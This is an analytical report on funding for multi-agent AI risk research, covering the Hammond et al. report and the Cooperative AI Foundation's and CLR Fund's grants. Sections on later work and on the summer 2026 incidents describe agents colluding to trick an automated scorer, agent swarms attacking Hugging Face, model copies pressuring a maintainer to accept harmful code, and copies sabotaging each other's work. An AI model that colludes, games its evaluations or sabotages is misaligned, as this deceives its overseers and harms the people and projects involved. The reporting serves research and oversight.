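Hammond and colleagues sort most of their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Under evaluation, they want developers to test models interacting with each other as well as in isolation. They propose tests of how well models cooperate, tests of whether groups of models can manipulate people or get round safeguards, and open-ended simulations of large populations. They also ask for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Without those studies, nobody can tell whether a result like Piatti's 54% would hold in real fisheries. AI safety institutes are starting to develop ways of evaluating interactions among agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*.

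One proposed mitigation is peer incentivisation, in which agents reward each other for cooperating. In the restaurant example, each assistant could promise to pay the other 1.5 for booking only one table. If both book one table, the payments cancel out and Ana and Ben get 3 each. If Ana's assistant hoards while Ben's books one table, Ana gets 4 but owes 1.5, which leaves her with 2.5. When Ben's assistant hoards, Ana gets 1.5 if hers books one table and 1 if it hoards too. Booking one table is now better for each of them, whatever the other's assistant does.

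This only works if each assistant can see what the other has done and cannot avoid paying. When the report appeared, researchers had developed such methods for fairly simple agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had really transferred the methods to language models, or to real settings with the necessary means of monitoring and payment. A grant could help to fill this well-defined gap. The other mitigations they propose include secure protocols for interactions between agents and ways to stabilise networks that contain hostile members.

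*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls for collaboration with fields that have dealt with similar problems for longer. Financial regulators, for example, already halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Cartea and colleagues (2022) found that making traders choose from a coarser set of prices can obstruct collusion among trading algorithms. The report also calls for lawyers to work out who is liable when several agents contribute to a harm and no single one caused it.

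### What the report asks of funders

The chapter on governance contains a short passage called "Supporting Research on Multi-Agent Risks". In it, Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments and other public and private bodies could fund research, organise prizes and competitions, or build infrastructure for researchers. They give ARIA, the US National Science Foundation and the Cooperative AI Foundation itself as examples of existing funders. They also say that researchers need to identify the specific chains of events that could lead to harm, and would benefit from working with regulators in areas such as finance and cybersecurity.

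The report justifies this spending on the grounds that a better understanding of the risks makes it easier to set priorities. It sets few priorities itself. It lists 40 research directions under its ten headings, but does not rank the headings by risk, estimate the probability of any failure or estimate the cost of any direction.

The report still gives some hints about where money would do most good. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, which is a reason to spend less on it. Conflict and collusion, however, may get worse as systems improve, because the agents' own goals lead them towards the bad outcome. Like the partners in the joint call, Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication protocols unaided. They also expect companies to invest too little in tools for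 monitoring agents and reporting incidents, and say this may justify some government support.

Of the three tests from the previous section, the report covers neglectedness most fully. For example, it cites only a handful of studies on collusion that involve language models, and even fewer that propose remedies. It covers tractability in less detail, and it offers almost nothing that a funder could use to compare the importance of two risks. This was understandable in early 2025, when there were few deployed systems to learn from. But a funder can find a heading in the report to justify almost any project on interacting agents, so the report is more useful for generating grant ideas than for rejecting applications.

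### The authors and their interests

Several authors, including Hammond and the trustee Jesse Clifton, have links to the foundation that published the report. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who led the part on security, thanks the foundation, OpenAI, Schmidt Futures and the British government for financial support. In July 2026, the foundation's blog featured Niklas Lauffer, who contributed to the part on miscoordination, as one of its fellows. Seven authors list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, which became a partner in the joint funding call the year after the report was published.

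In an early talk with the same title as the report, Hammond said that the foundation was working on multi-agent tests for Britain's new AI Safety Institute, and that anyone who wanted funding to work on multi-agent risks should talk to him.

Many of the report's contributors work in the field and stand to gain if funders follow its recommendations. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and it would be hard to write a good survey of such a small field without them. But the report is probably more reliable about what could go wrong than about how much attention those risks deserve.

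It would also be a mistake to cite the report as the joint opinion of 44 experts on any single claim. According to a note on the first page, "authorship does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report", and the contributions do not necessarily reflect the views of the foundation, its trustees or its funders. Thirteen of the 44 authors were advisers, and twelve of them gave guidance only on particular sections.

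### Later work on the same risks

The report soon reached readers outside AI research. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, for instance, wrote about the report's claim that people underestimate how much multi-agent risks differ from single-agent risks. Researchers have since questioned some of the taxonomy's boundaries, though they were not always criticizing the report itself.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In its experiments, a group of agents works on a joint task, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and a few may form a coalition with its own aim. Such collusion does not fit neatly into the two questions behind the taxonomy, because the designers want all the agents to cooperate but do not want some of them to cooperate against the rest.

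Their measure of collusion compares what the whole group achieves with and without the coalition's interference. A coalition $S$ counts as collusive at level $\Delta$ if

$$F(x^\star) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

where $F$ is the score on the joint task, $x^\star$ is what the agents do in normal operation, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the coalition does instead, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is what everybody else does. If the group normally scores 100 and the coalition's choices reduce this to 85, the coalition is collusive for any $\Delta$ up to 15. An honest mistake could cause the same loss, so Nakamura and colleagues also have a language model read the agents' messages for signs of a plot.

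They tested nineteen models and gave some of the agents a private channel. Most models showed some tendency to collude over it without being prompted. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then did not act on the plan. Monitors would therefore need to see the messages to catch the attempts, and the actions to avoid overestimating the damage. In one of the unprompted exchanges that they print, two agents only divide up tasks to avoid duplicating work, so "collusion" may be a strong word for some of what they found.

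In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) agree that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion when they interact. Hammond and colleagues list norms and institutions among many possible remedies, but Pierucci and colleagues make them central. They want a system of explicit rules, monitoring and sanctions that operates while the agents are running and gives them the most to gain from behaving well. If the paper is right, a funder should spend less on training agents to be cooperative and more on the rules and enforcement around them. Enforcement is the weak point, since agents that can hide collusion from their victims may also be able to hide it from the monitor.

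The Cooperative AI Foundation has moved in a similar direction. Its *New Memo* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls for standard identities for agents, tests of how they interact, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Most of these ideas were already in the report's governance chapter. Choosing five areas for action from a much longer list is a step towards setting priorities, which the report did not do.

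### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, real incidents tested parts of the report. In the largest, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR and Redwood Research, two AI risk research organisations, investigated the attack independently, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits for using its models. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that much of the agents' communication was about how to trick the automated scorer on tasks they could not solve honestly. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

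The other incident became known in early August. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when copies of the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. Copies in separate test runs also used public websites to coordinate.

Both incidents count as collusion in the taxonomy because the agents cooperated when the testers wanted them to work independently. They look quite different from the report's standard example, in which competing sellers raise prices, because the agents were not rivals and each group appears to have had a single principal. The incidents fit the broader part of the definition, which covers unwanted cooperation between agents with compatible goals.

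Anderson writes that all of this was anticipated, and he quotes the report's warning that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual agent has. This is fair, but almost any incident would fit a taxonomy with three broad failure modes and seven overlapping risk factors. A more informative test is whether the events support the report's less obvious claims.

Emergent agency is worth checking against this incident because the report had no case study for it. The OpenAI agents used methods that other agents had shared, and some might have failed without this help, so the group probably had abilities that its members lacked. The evidence is mixed, though, because Anderson also cites results from Anthropic in which a coordinated group found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents did with the same amount of computation. The evidence for an emergent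 goal is weaker still, since the agents were probably already trying to cheat and the swarm kept to the narrow aim of getting the answers to its test. Anderson argues that future swarms will tend towards more ambitious goals because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, but he admits that this incident gives mixed evidence for that claim. He also notes that OpenAI had switched off some monitoring and weakened the models' tendency to refuse, so the agents may have behaved worse than ordinary products would.

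Anderson's most useful addition to the taxonomy is that protecting against one failure mode can make another more likely. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to the swarm. That training presumably reduces miscoordination, but it may have made collusion easier. If developers instead rewarded each agent for its own contribution, agents would have a reason to claim credit for other agents' work. Training them to compete may produce conflict. A funder who supports work on each failure mode separately could therefore pay for remedies that undo one another.

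He also describes an experiment in which agents working for one principal did not share a goal, although Hammond and colleagues expect agents to share a goal most often in that situation. Anthropic gave several copies of Claude slightly different instructions for the same body of code, and the copies tried to stop one another's work, in some cases through sabotage. This was conflict rather than miscoordination, and good instructions would presumably have prevented it. But large organisations give their employees incompatible instructions all the time, and there is no obvious reason why they would treat agents differently.

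None of these cases involved agents that faithfully served different principals, as Ana's and Ben's assistants do. The incidents make it much harder to dismiss multi-agent risks as hypothetical, but the evidence on conflict between principals still comes from theory, simulations and experience with people. Both incidents began in security tests, so if funders follow the report's advice and pay for more tests with large groups of agents, they will also need to pay for secure places to run them.

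## What the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded, and how its calls changed

The Cooperative AI Foundation had been making grants for more than three years when it published its report on multi-agent risks. The table combines the twelve grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed by December 2024 with five it added in July 2025. The last column sorts them roughly by method or subject.

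| Years | Recipient | Amount | Subject | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | A new laboratory for the game theory of cooperating machines | Theory |
| 2021–2023 | Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, University of Oxford | £166,370 | A researcher for a new laboratory on learning among several agents | Reinforcement learning |
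| 2023–2024 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $134,175 | A contest in Melting Pot, a set of test games for learning agents | Reinforcement learning |
| 2023 | Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Agents that steer how other agents learn | Reinforcement learning |
| 2023–2025 | Joseph Halpern, Cornell University | $123,682 | Definitions of individual and shared intent | Theory |
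| 2023–2025 | Wolfram Barfuss, University of Bonn | €172,000 | Cooperation that learning agents develop spontaneously | Reinforcement learning |
| 2023–2025 | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models | Language models |
| 2024 | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard University | $140,000 | Leaders whose commitments lead others to cooperate | Reinforcement learning |
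| 2024–2025 | Ariel Procaccia, Harvard University | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of a group | Theory |
| 2024–2025 | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford University | $500,000 | How people judge whether agents help or hinder one another | People |
| 2024–2026 | Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, University of Michigan | $347,424 | Measures of cooperation among competing AI systems | Language models |
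| 2024–2026 | Max Kleiman-Weiner, University of Washington | $293,574 | Norms that emerge among self-interested agents | Language models |
| 2024–2025 | Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Fast adaptation to unfamiliar partners | Reinforcement learning |
| 2024–2027 | Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard University | $213,707 | Support for humanitarian negotiators | People |
| 2025–2026 | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite | Language models |
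| 2025–2026 | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor | Measures of AI systems' ability to coerce | Language models |
| 2025 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Risks to international security from interacting agents | Governance |

The grants total $3,086,800, £250,714, €172,000 and 1,012,830 Swedish kronor, or about $3.7 million at $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 kronor to the dollar. Five-sixths of this went to universities in the United States. This total is as of July 2025. By then the foundation had made four more grants without publishing the details, and its latest list is dated 20 April 2026, so the total to date is probably higher.

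The two grants from 2021 helped build research groups. Conitzer used his to start a laboratory, and Foerster's new group at Oxford hired Schroeder de Witt, who later led the security part of the 2025 report. Most later grants pay for a defined project.

Procaccia's project is a good example of the theoretical work. An AI system that serves several people has to combine what they want, and adding up their scores is unreliable because nobody knows whether one person's 4 means the same as another's. Suppose one plan gives Ana 4 and Ben 1, while another gives Ana 2 and Ben 3, so both total 5. If Ana multiplies all her scores by ten, the totals become 41 and 23, and the first plan scores higher even though nobody's wishes have changed. One of Procaccia's two approaches is to multiply people's scores together instead, which economists call Nash welfare. The products are 4 and 6 on Ana's old scale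 and 40 and 60 on her new one, so the second plan scores higher either way. The other approach is a vote, which uses only each person's ranking of the options.

### How the mix of subjects moved

| Group | Projects that began in 2021–2023 | Projects that began in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | $624,000 (38%) | $233,000 (11%) |
| Reinforcement learning | $553,000 (34%) | $291,000 (14%) |
| Language models | $450,000 (28%) | $802,000 (39%) |
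| People | $0 | $714,000 (34%) |
| Governance | $0 | $37,000 (2%) |

The foundation seems to have moved from abstract theory and small learning agents towards language models and people. With only 17 grants, though, the percentages can depend on how a single project is classified. Chakraborty and Wellman study both language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. If their project counted as reinforcement learning, the share for language models would fall from 28% to 22% instead of rising. The number of grants is less sensitive to this choice. One of the seven earlier projects is about language models, compared with three or four of the ten later ones.

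The foundation's contests changed in the same direction. Its 2023 contest used Melting Pot, where agents learn by reinforcement, and its 2024 contest used Concordia, where language models act in text-based worlds. One would expect this of a funder that wants its research to apply to the most advanced systems, since those systems had changed.

Governance work has received very little grant money, but the foundation's staff do some of it themselves. They took part in drafting the European Union's Code of Practice for AI. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), later drafts included most of the staff's proposals on multi-agent risks.

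### The grants and the $15 million

The published grants total about a quarter of the $15 million that Macroscopic Ventures committed. The comparison is a little unfair because the commitment also pays for staff and events and arrives in yearly instalments. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* gives a better idea of where the money went. The last row, on staff, comes from OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*.

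| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| Total spending | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |
| Grants to institutions | £0 | £1.80 million | £0.75 million |
| Employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Over the three years, the foundation received £6.76 million and awarded £2.55 million to institutions, or 38% of its income. Grants made up 77% of its spending in 2023 but 43% in 2024. The share fell because grants dropped by more than half while other spending, such as salaries and events, rose from about £0.55 million to £0.98 million.

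The Cooperative AI Foundation added unspent money to its reserves, which stood at £2.72 million at the end of 2024. That was 18 times the £150,000 minimum it aims to keep, and enough for a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate. It held its money as cash in accounts that paid no interest. Its bank balance was just under £4 million, so an account paying 4% would have earned about £150,000 a year, roughly the size of its median grant.

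### Fellowships, schools and partner programmes

The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds the training of researchers. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists a planned fellowship scheme as "on hold". The scheme opened to doctoral students in autumn 2024 and attracted 150 applications. Staff judged 30% of them, or about 45, to be relevant and of high quality. Sixteen students received offers, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits.

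For the second round, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places. It calls this a 35% increase on the first round, but 240 is 60% more than the first round's 150, so the foundation must have made a mistake or counted the two rounds differently. Fully funded fellows can receive up to $40,000 a year for three years, or $120,000 in total, which is about as much as Halpern's whole research grant. The foundation describes these fellows as the top 1% of applicants. If this is literal, only two or three fellows have full funding, compared with eight in the first round.

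One of the 14 new fellows plans to look inside models for the computations that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will build "honeypot" agents, which act as bait for agents inclined to collude. At least four work on helping groups of people deliberate or agree. The 2026 joint call excludes projects whose main aim is human cooperation, so the fellowship is now one of the few ways the foundation still supports it. Three of the fellows study under people who have received research grants from the foundation (Foerster, Procaccia and Doshi-Velez), but that may just be because so few professors supervise this kind of work.

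The summer schools are for people at an earlier stage. The 2023 school had about 50 participants, and the 2024 school in Santa Cruz, California, had 46, mostly students who had just started a doctorate or hoped to start one soon. In the foundation's survey, 74% of those in Santa Cruz said the school had increased their motivation to work in cooperative AI. This is encouraging, but applicants to such a school are already keen, and motivation in the week of an enjoyable event is a poor guide to careers. It would cost very little to find out how many of the 46 work in the field three years later.

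The foundation also pays for places on other organisations' programmes, such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* puts the cost of sponsoring two scholars there at $34,147. Kleiman-Weiner, who had a research grant from the foundation, mentored them. One scholar worked on measuring how much power a language-model agent has, and the other on how well models estimate the reliability of their own and other models' knowledge.

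PIBBSS, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, used the foundation's support to offer up to six places in the summer of 2025 to people who study cooperation in fields such as anthropology, political science or biology. Fellows received $3,000 a month for three months, plus $1,000 a month if they had to move, so six fellows would have cost at most $72,000 in stipends. An earlier fellow, Aron Vallinder, worked with Edward Hughes on a study of how cooperation evolves among language models, which used Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. These stipends are small compared with the research grants, and at least one seems to have supported work that researchers in the field already cite.

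### Three grants from 350 applications

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation committed £1.81 million to new research, far more than its target of $1.18 million. The money went to well-known researchers at universities such as Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley. At the end of that year the foundation opened a new process with four deadlines a year, and it expected to commit up to £1.57 million in 2024 if it received enough good proposals.

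The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted to keep the scope of its 2024 call "as wide as possible", and it encouraged applicants from outside computer science. Every applicant submitted a full proposal of up to five pages with a project plan and a budget. The foundation says most applicants spent 20 to 30 hours on the proposal.

The foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, worth about £660,000 in total. It asked for revisions to two more, which would have cost about £170,000. The success rate was below 1%, or 1.4% if both revised proposals succeeded. The three grants came to about 42% of the planned maximum, and all five would have come to 53%. If the typical applicant spent 20 to 30 hours, the applications took 7,000 to 10,500 hours, or four to six years of full-time work.

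In December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation published an account of what went wrong with its call for proposals. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the others did not match its priorities. The foundation blamed itself for not explaining well enough what cooperative AI is and what it most wanted to fund. Researchers in the field disagree about the definition of cooperative AI, so a deliberately inclusive call was perhaps bound to be misunderstood.

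Feedback to rejected applicants also had the wrong effects. Several people with promising ideas never applied again despite encouragement. Others took any comment as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance. Every successful proposal needed revisions or was accepted with conditions.

A funder may receive too few good proposals because suitable researchers don't understand what it wants, or because there are too few suitable researchers. A clearer call should quickly help with the first problem, but the second would require the foundation to train people and wait. The retrospective mostly treats poor communication as the cause. The foundation's evidence fits either explanation, because the irrelevant applications show that many people misread the call but don't show how many capable people never saw it.

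The year's published reports are less frank. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists the £657,000 in new grants among the foundation's activities without mentioning that this was less than half the budget. Tilli acknowledges that many funded projects are unfinished, and that the impact report therefore mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter. That is fair for such a young organisation, but it makes the retrospective more useful to donors.

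### What changed in 2025

The foundation replaced the open scope with a list of research areas, and applicants had to choose at least one. It cut rounds from four a year to two. Applicants now began with a two-page pre-proposal, and only those with the best pre-proposals would write a full proposal. Those applicants would also get comments in time to change their plans, which makes sense because every successful proposal in 2024 had needed changes or conditions.

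A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for one-person projects lasting up to a year. Reviewers would consider both the project's value and how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career. The foundation expected most applicants to have finished their doctorates within the past two or three years, though it was open to slightly more senior people. The first award went to Hatz, an associate professor, for a project on coercion. The project fits the foundation's priorities well, but her position seems senior for an early-career grant.

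The foundation also shifted decisions from outsiders to its staff. In 2024 its technical staff chose which proposals to send to external reviewers, and a committee of senior outside researchers then recommended which to fund. The foundation had hoped this would bring in expertise and avoid leaving decisions to a handful of people. But the committee's members were volunteers with other jobs, and they changed from round to round, so nobody learned much from earlier decisions or had to answer for them. From the third round, the committee held a second meeting to check the staff's early choices, which added about a week and more work. Under the new rules, staff make the recommendations, while outside advisers look at the shortlist and the final choices and can make their own recommendations.

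The field is so small that conflicts of interest remain even when the Cooperative AI Foundation relies on outsiders. Three of the seven advisers on its website, Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, have received its grants. Grants to these three and to Khan, an affiliate, make up about a third of the money in the foundation's published list. The four probably did not advise on their own grants, because their projects all began by 2023 and the foundation planned to appoint its first official advisers in 2024. The foundation allows advisers and affiliates to apply, and gives external reviewers a larger role in judging those applications.

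The trustees now make the final decision on most grants. In 2023 they did so only for grants above £200,000, but by the 2024 accounts they had lowered this limit to £50,000, and the median grant is about £150,000. Staff have therefore gained influence mainly over which proposals the trustees see.

Early results suggest more, smaller grants. Three of the published projects began in 2025, making seven with the four unpublished grants, although the peace institute's study may not have come through the open call. The three published grants total about $198,000, less than half of what Jaques and Levine received. The foundation planned two rounds for 2025, but it now lists only one deadline for its own research grants, in January 2025.

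### Rejecting more good proposals by mistake

In 2024, staff who were unsure about a proposal sent it on to the next stage. For 2025, the foundation decided to reject doubtful proposals early, accepting that it would lose some good projects. This is a strange choice for a funder that could not find enough good projects, and the foundation admits that it might seem counterintuitive.

The foundation's main reason is that it can do more good by increasing "true positives", the valuable projects it funds, than by reducing "false negatives", the valuable projects it turns down. But with a fixed set of applications, increasing one always reduces the other. If ten applications deserve a grant and the foundation funds eight of them instead of seven, it turns down two instead of three.

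The argument works only if the time saved brings in more good applications or improves the ones that arrive. If $G$ applications deserve funding and the foundation wrongly rejects a share $m$ of them, it funds

$$G(1 - m).$$

Suppose that $G$ is 10 and $m$ is 10%, so the foundation funds nine good applications. If faster decisions raise $m$ to 30%, it needs 13 good applications to fund nine again. Saving time therefore has to produce about 30% more good applications before the foundation funds more of them than it did before. These numbers are invented, and the foundation has published no estimate of $m$.

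The foundation also had money left over, which can make rejecting a good project a worse mistake. A funder that always spends its whole budget can give that project's money to another that is nearly as good, so it loses only the difference between them. When money is left over, the rejected project may have no replacement, in which case the funder loses everything the project would have achieved.

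The foundation's better argument is that its staff were short of time. Reviewing proposals took up so much of their time that other work suffered, and much of the effort went into proposals with little chance of funding. If those proposals rarely succeed, rejecting them early loses very little. Part of the time saved would go into detailed advice for the strongest applicants, who clearly needed it. The rest was supposed to go into outreach, such as webinars and talks, but the foundation did not expect to do much more of this in the first half of 2025. So the change was probably sensible, though for a narrower reason than the foundation gives. The foundation could check how often it rejects proposals that deserve funding by sending a few randomly chosen rejected pre-proposals to full review.

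### What the 2025 call ruled out

In its 2025 call, the foundation described its limits more precisely, saying it would generally not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. A person and a machine are technically two agents, so without this rule almost any alignment project could be presented as work on cooperation. Procaccia's work would still qualify, since it aims to align a system with a group.

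The foundation also gave low priority to settings where all the agents share a goal, because it believes the most important failures happen when goals differ. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to matter less over time. Giving these settings low priority looks more doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face, since those agents seem to have had compatible aims. A proposal to study such swarms might have scored poorly in 2025.

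The foundation also prefers work that could affect very large numbers of people to narrower applications, such as coordination between self-driving cars. It is wary of experiments that depend on features of today's models and of theories whose assumptions are too restrictive to apply to real systems. It wants "AI for cooperation", which does not necessarily include work that helps people cooperate to build AI. Some of this was already in the FAQ for the 2024 call, which means many unsuccessful applicants that year had either not read it or not understood it.

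Within these limits, the foundation gave top priority to evaluating capabilities and propensities. Hatz's grant concerns a capability and Taylor's concerns a propensity. Several earlier grants, such as Khan's, paid instead for better methods of getting agents to cooperate. PIBBSS listed the same two topics first for its cooperative AI fellows, so the foundation's priorities also shaped a programme it did not run.

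### A new board and a chief executive

By 2026 few of the people who had set up the grant programme were still running the foundation. Its chief operating officer left in May 2023. Lewis Hammond, the research director, and a new managing director then led the foundation together for some time. Of the five founding trustees, only Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield remain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, resigned in March 2025, and Hadfield took over from Dafoe as chair in May. Audrey Tang, Jesse Clifton and Thore Graepel joined the board during that year.

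The foundation's online staff list no longer includes the managing director or Tilli, who managed the grants and now works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The foundation had moved decisions to its staff partly so that the same people would learn from one round to the next, and it loses some of that benefit if they leave.

In the spring of 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in an advertisement for a chief executive that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. It said that its activities, its research priorities and even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to change as a result. The foundation had replaced its wide scope with a precise one only about a year earlier.

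The new chief executive will also have to find other donors. Donations made up 99% of the foundation's income in 2023, all from Macroscopic Ventures. The accounts describe a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, presumably part of the original $15 million. If the money received in 2022 was the first instalment, the commitment ended in 2025, which would explain the interest in other donors. Having more of them would make the foundation less vulnerable to one funder's change of mind, though it may have to adapt its priorities to theirs, as it did when it joined Google DeepMind and others in the 2026 call.

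The foundation announced Brigit Goebelbecker's appointment on 8 September. Fernández Ashman describes a career spent mostly building and managing organisations. Goebelbecker worked on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, and earlier helped launch a cybersecurity programme in New York worth more than $100 million. In the job advertisement, the foundation had also asked for a well-developed understanding of cooperative AI and its technical concepts. On research, she will presumably rely a good deal on Hammond, who stays as research director.

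Hadfield wants the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts". In 2024 the foundation had the money to do so but lacked suitable proposals, so Goebelbecker will need to find more good researchers as well as more donors.

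## What the Center on Long-Term Risk has funded, and how its own research changed

The Center on Long-Term Risk does its own research and also runs the CLR Fund, which makes grants to outside people and institutions. Three managers decide on the grants by simple majority. According to the center's *CLR Fund*, the grants do not support the center or its affiliated projects, because of the conflict of interest. Donors who want to fund the center's own research therefore have to give to it directly.

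The two roles are less separate when it comes to people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists two of the fund's three managers, Tobias Baumann and Stefan Torges, as trustees of the center. The third, Emery Cooper, is a former researcher there. In 2024 the fund paid Niels Warncke £3,200 and Dylan Xu $3,000 for projects with the center's staff, shortly before both became fellows there. Warncke now leads the center's empirical research. The grants were small, but they come close to what the rule is meant to prevent.

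### Forty-six grants

The fund has published 46 grants since 2018. The table groups them by main purpose and date of first payment. The number of grants is in brackets, and amounts are rounded to whole units.

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent and cooperation research | $430,225 (4) | $24,277 and £28,000 (4) | None |
| Decision theory | $108,953 (2) | £12,600 (2) | £1,200 (1) |
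| Study and career support | $447,440 (9) | $189,466 and £67,535 (8) | None |
| Other subjects | $174,839 (5) | $10,000, £81,320 and €2,500 (9) | $6,300 (2) |
| All grants | $1,161,458 (20) | $223,743, £189,455 and €2,500 (23) | $6,300 and £1,200 (3) |

At the exchange rates used earlier for the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants, this is about $1.64 million, less than half the total of the foundation's published grants. Study and career support received 44% of the money and multi-agent research 30%. Four of the scholarships went to people studying multi-agent learning, multi-agent safety or cooperation. Counting these scholarships as multi-agent research raises its share to about half.

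The other subjects range from wild animal suffering to how soon advanced AI will arrive. They include Kaj Sotala's "multi-agent models of mind", which received $50,083 and concern the parts of a single mind rather than several AI systems.

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is relevant to a fund concerned with suffering because advanced AI systems might cooperate without any contact. Suppose Ana's and Ben's restaurant assistants are exact copies of one program and cannot communicate. Each can work out that the other will reason as it does, so if it books one table, the other probably will too. Under some decision theories, this is a reason to book one table, but under others it isn't, because neither assistant's choice causes the other's. Researchers call such interactions acausal. The fund paid $81,503 to free the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed from teaching for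 a year so that he could work on theories of the first kind. The fund's managers hoped this work would eventually help AI systems reach more cooperative outcomes, but they were unsure whether it would ever apply to AI safety.

### Three bets on cooperation

The largest grant, $251,060 in October 2021, went to the University of Michigan for Michael Wellman's research on bargaining. Wellman uses empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for games that are too complicated to write down. Researchers choose a few strategies, such as a bargaining program that never lowers its demand and another that lowers it slowly. They run every strategy against every other many times and put the average results in a table like Ana and Ben's. They can then look for stable combinations, train new strategies that do well against them, and add those strategies to the table.

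The grant covered two years of a graduate student's work, some of Wellman's own time, and other costs. The managers expected the project to help because its publications might draw researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning towards bargaining problems, and because other researchers might use the training environments and algorithms it produced. They disagreed about the merit of this line of research but concluded that it was "a bet worth taking". The grant accounts for about half of everything the fund has spent on multi-agent research. The Cooperative AI Foundation later gave Wellman and a colleague a larger grant, which suggests at least that another funder also thought well of him.

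Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 in May 2021 to spend a year studying what it means for two agents to cooperate. He planned to prove theorems about agents that can read each other's source code. An agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can do so safely, but it will treat an equally friendly agent as an enemy if that agent's code has one extra space. The center wanted agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent that is trying to cooperate, which requires defining "trying to cooperate." The managers thought the question was central to the center's agenda but were uncertain whether Stiennon's methods were ideal. They wrote that he would have had to work in industry without the grant.

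Samuel Martin's project addressed a more basic question, which was what multi-agent safety research is meant to prevent. Several groups had published agendas for the field by 2021, but the managers saw significant uncertainty about which concrete failures the work would prevent and what success would look like. They gave Martin £12,000 for three months to connect the research to scenarios of existential catastrophe, then renewed the grant twice at £24,000 for six months each. In January 2023 he received another £26,000 to link multi-agent research to s-risk scenarios, which brought his total to £86,000. This was probably money well spent, because a funder without concrete scenarios can't easily tell a useful project from an interesting one, though it seems odd to pay for this work while already supporting the field. Hammond and colleagues were still asking for such scenarios in 2025.

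The managers were often frank about weak applications too. In 2019 a team asked for $75,000 to model cooperation in technology races and got $20,000. One reviewer was tentatively negative about the project, and the managers encouraged the team to consider other research.

### Bets on people

The fund gave Johannes Treutlein $144,579 for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto, focused on multi-agent reinforcement learning. It paid in three parts because the pandemic delayed his studies and he later extended them. The managers saw the money as an investment in his career in technical AI safety, although he did not intend to make s-risks his main focus. Treutlein had worked at the center, and two of the three managers had worked with him. The managers considered this conflict of interest and went ahead, arguing that grants within their existing network were particularly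 cost-effective, presumably because they needed less time to assess people they already knew. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell such grants from favouritism.

Caspar Oesterheld received two payments of $50,000 while he was a doctoral student at Duke University. The managers expected the money to give him more time for research and let him travel to collaborators. Oesterheld had also been a researcher at the center from 2016 to 2018. The managers' published reasons mention Treutlein's earlier job there but not Oesterheld's.

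The cost of such support can look high. Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics at Michigan, received $83,343 over three semesters. He estimated that the first payment of $36,081, which covered tuition and a stipend, would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours at about $160 an hour. The managers justified the grant partly by its effect on his career, since they and his supervisor thought a teaching job would be much worse for him.

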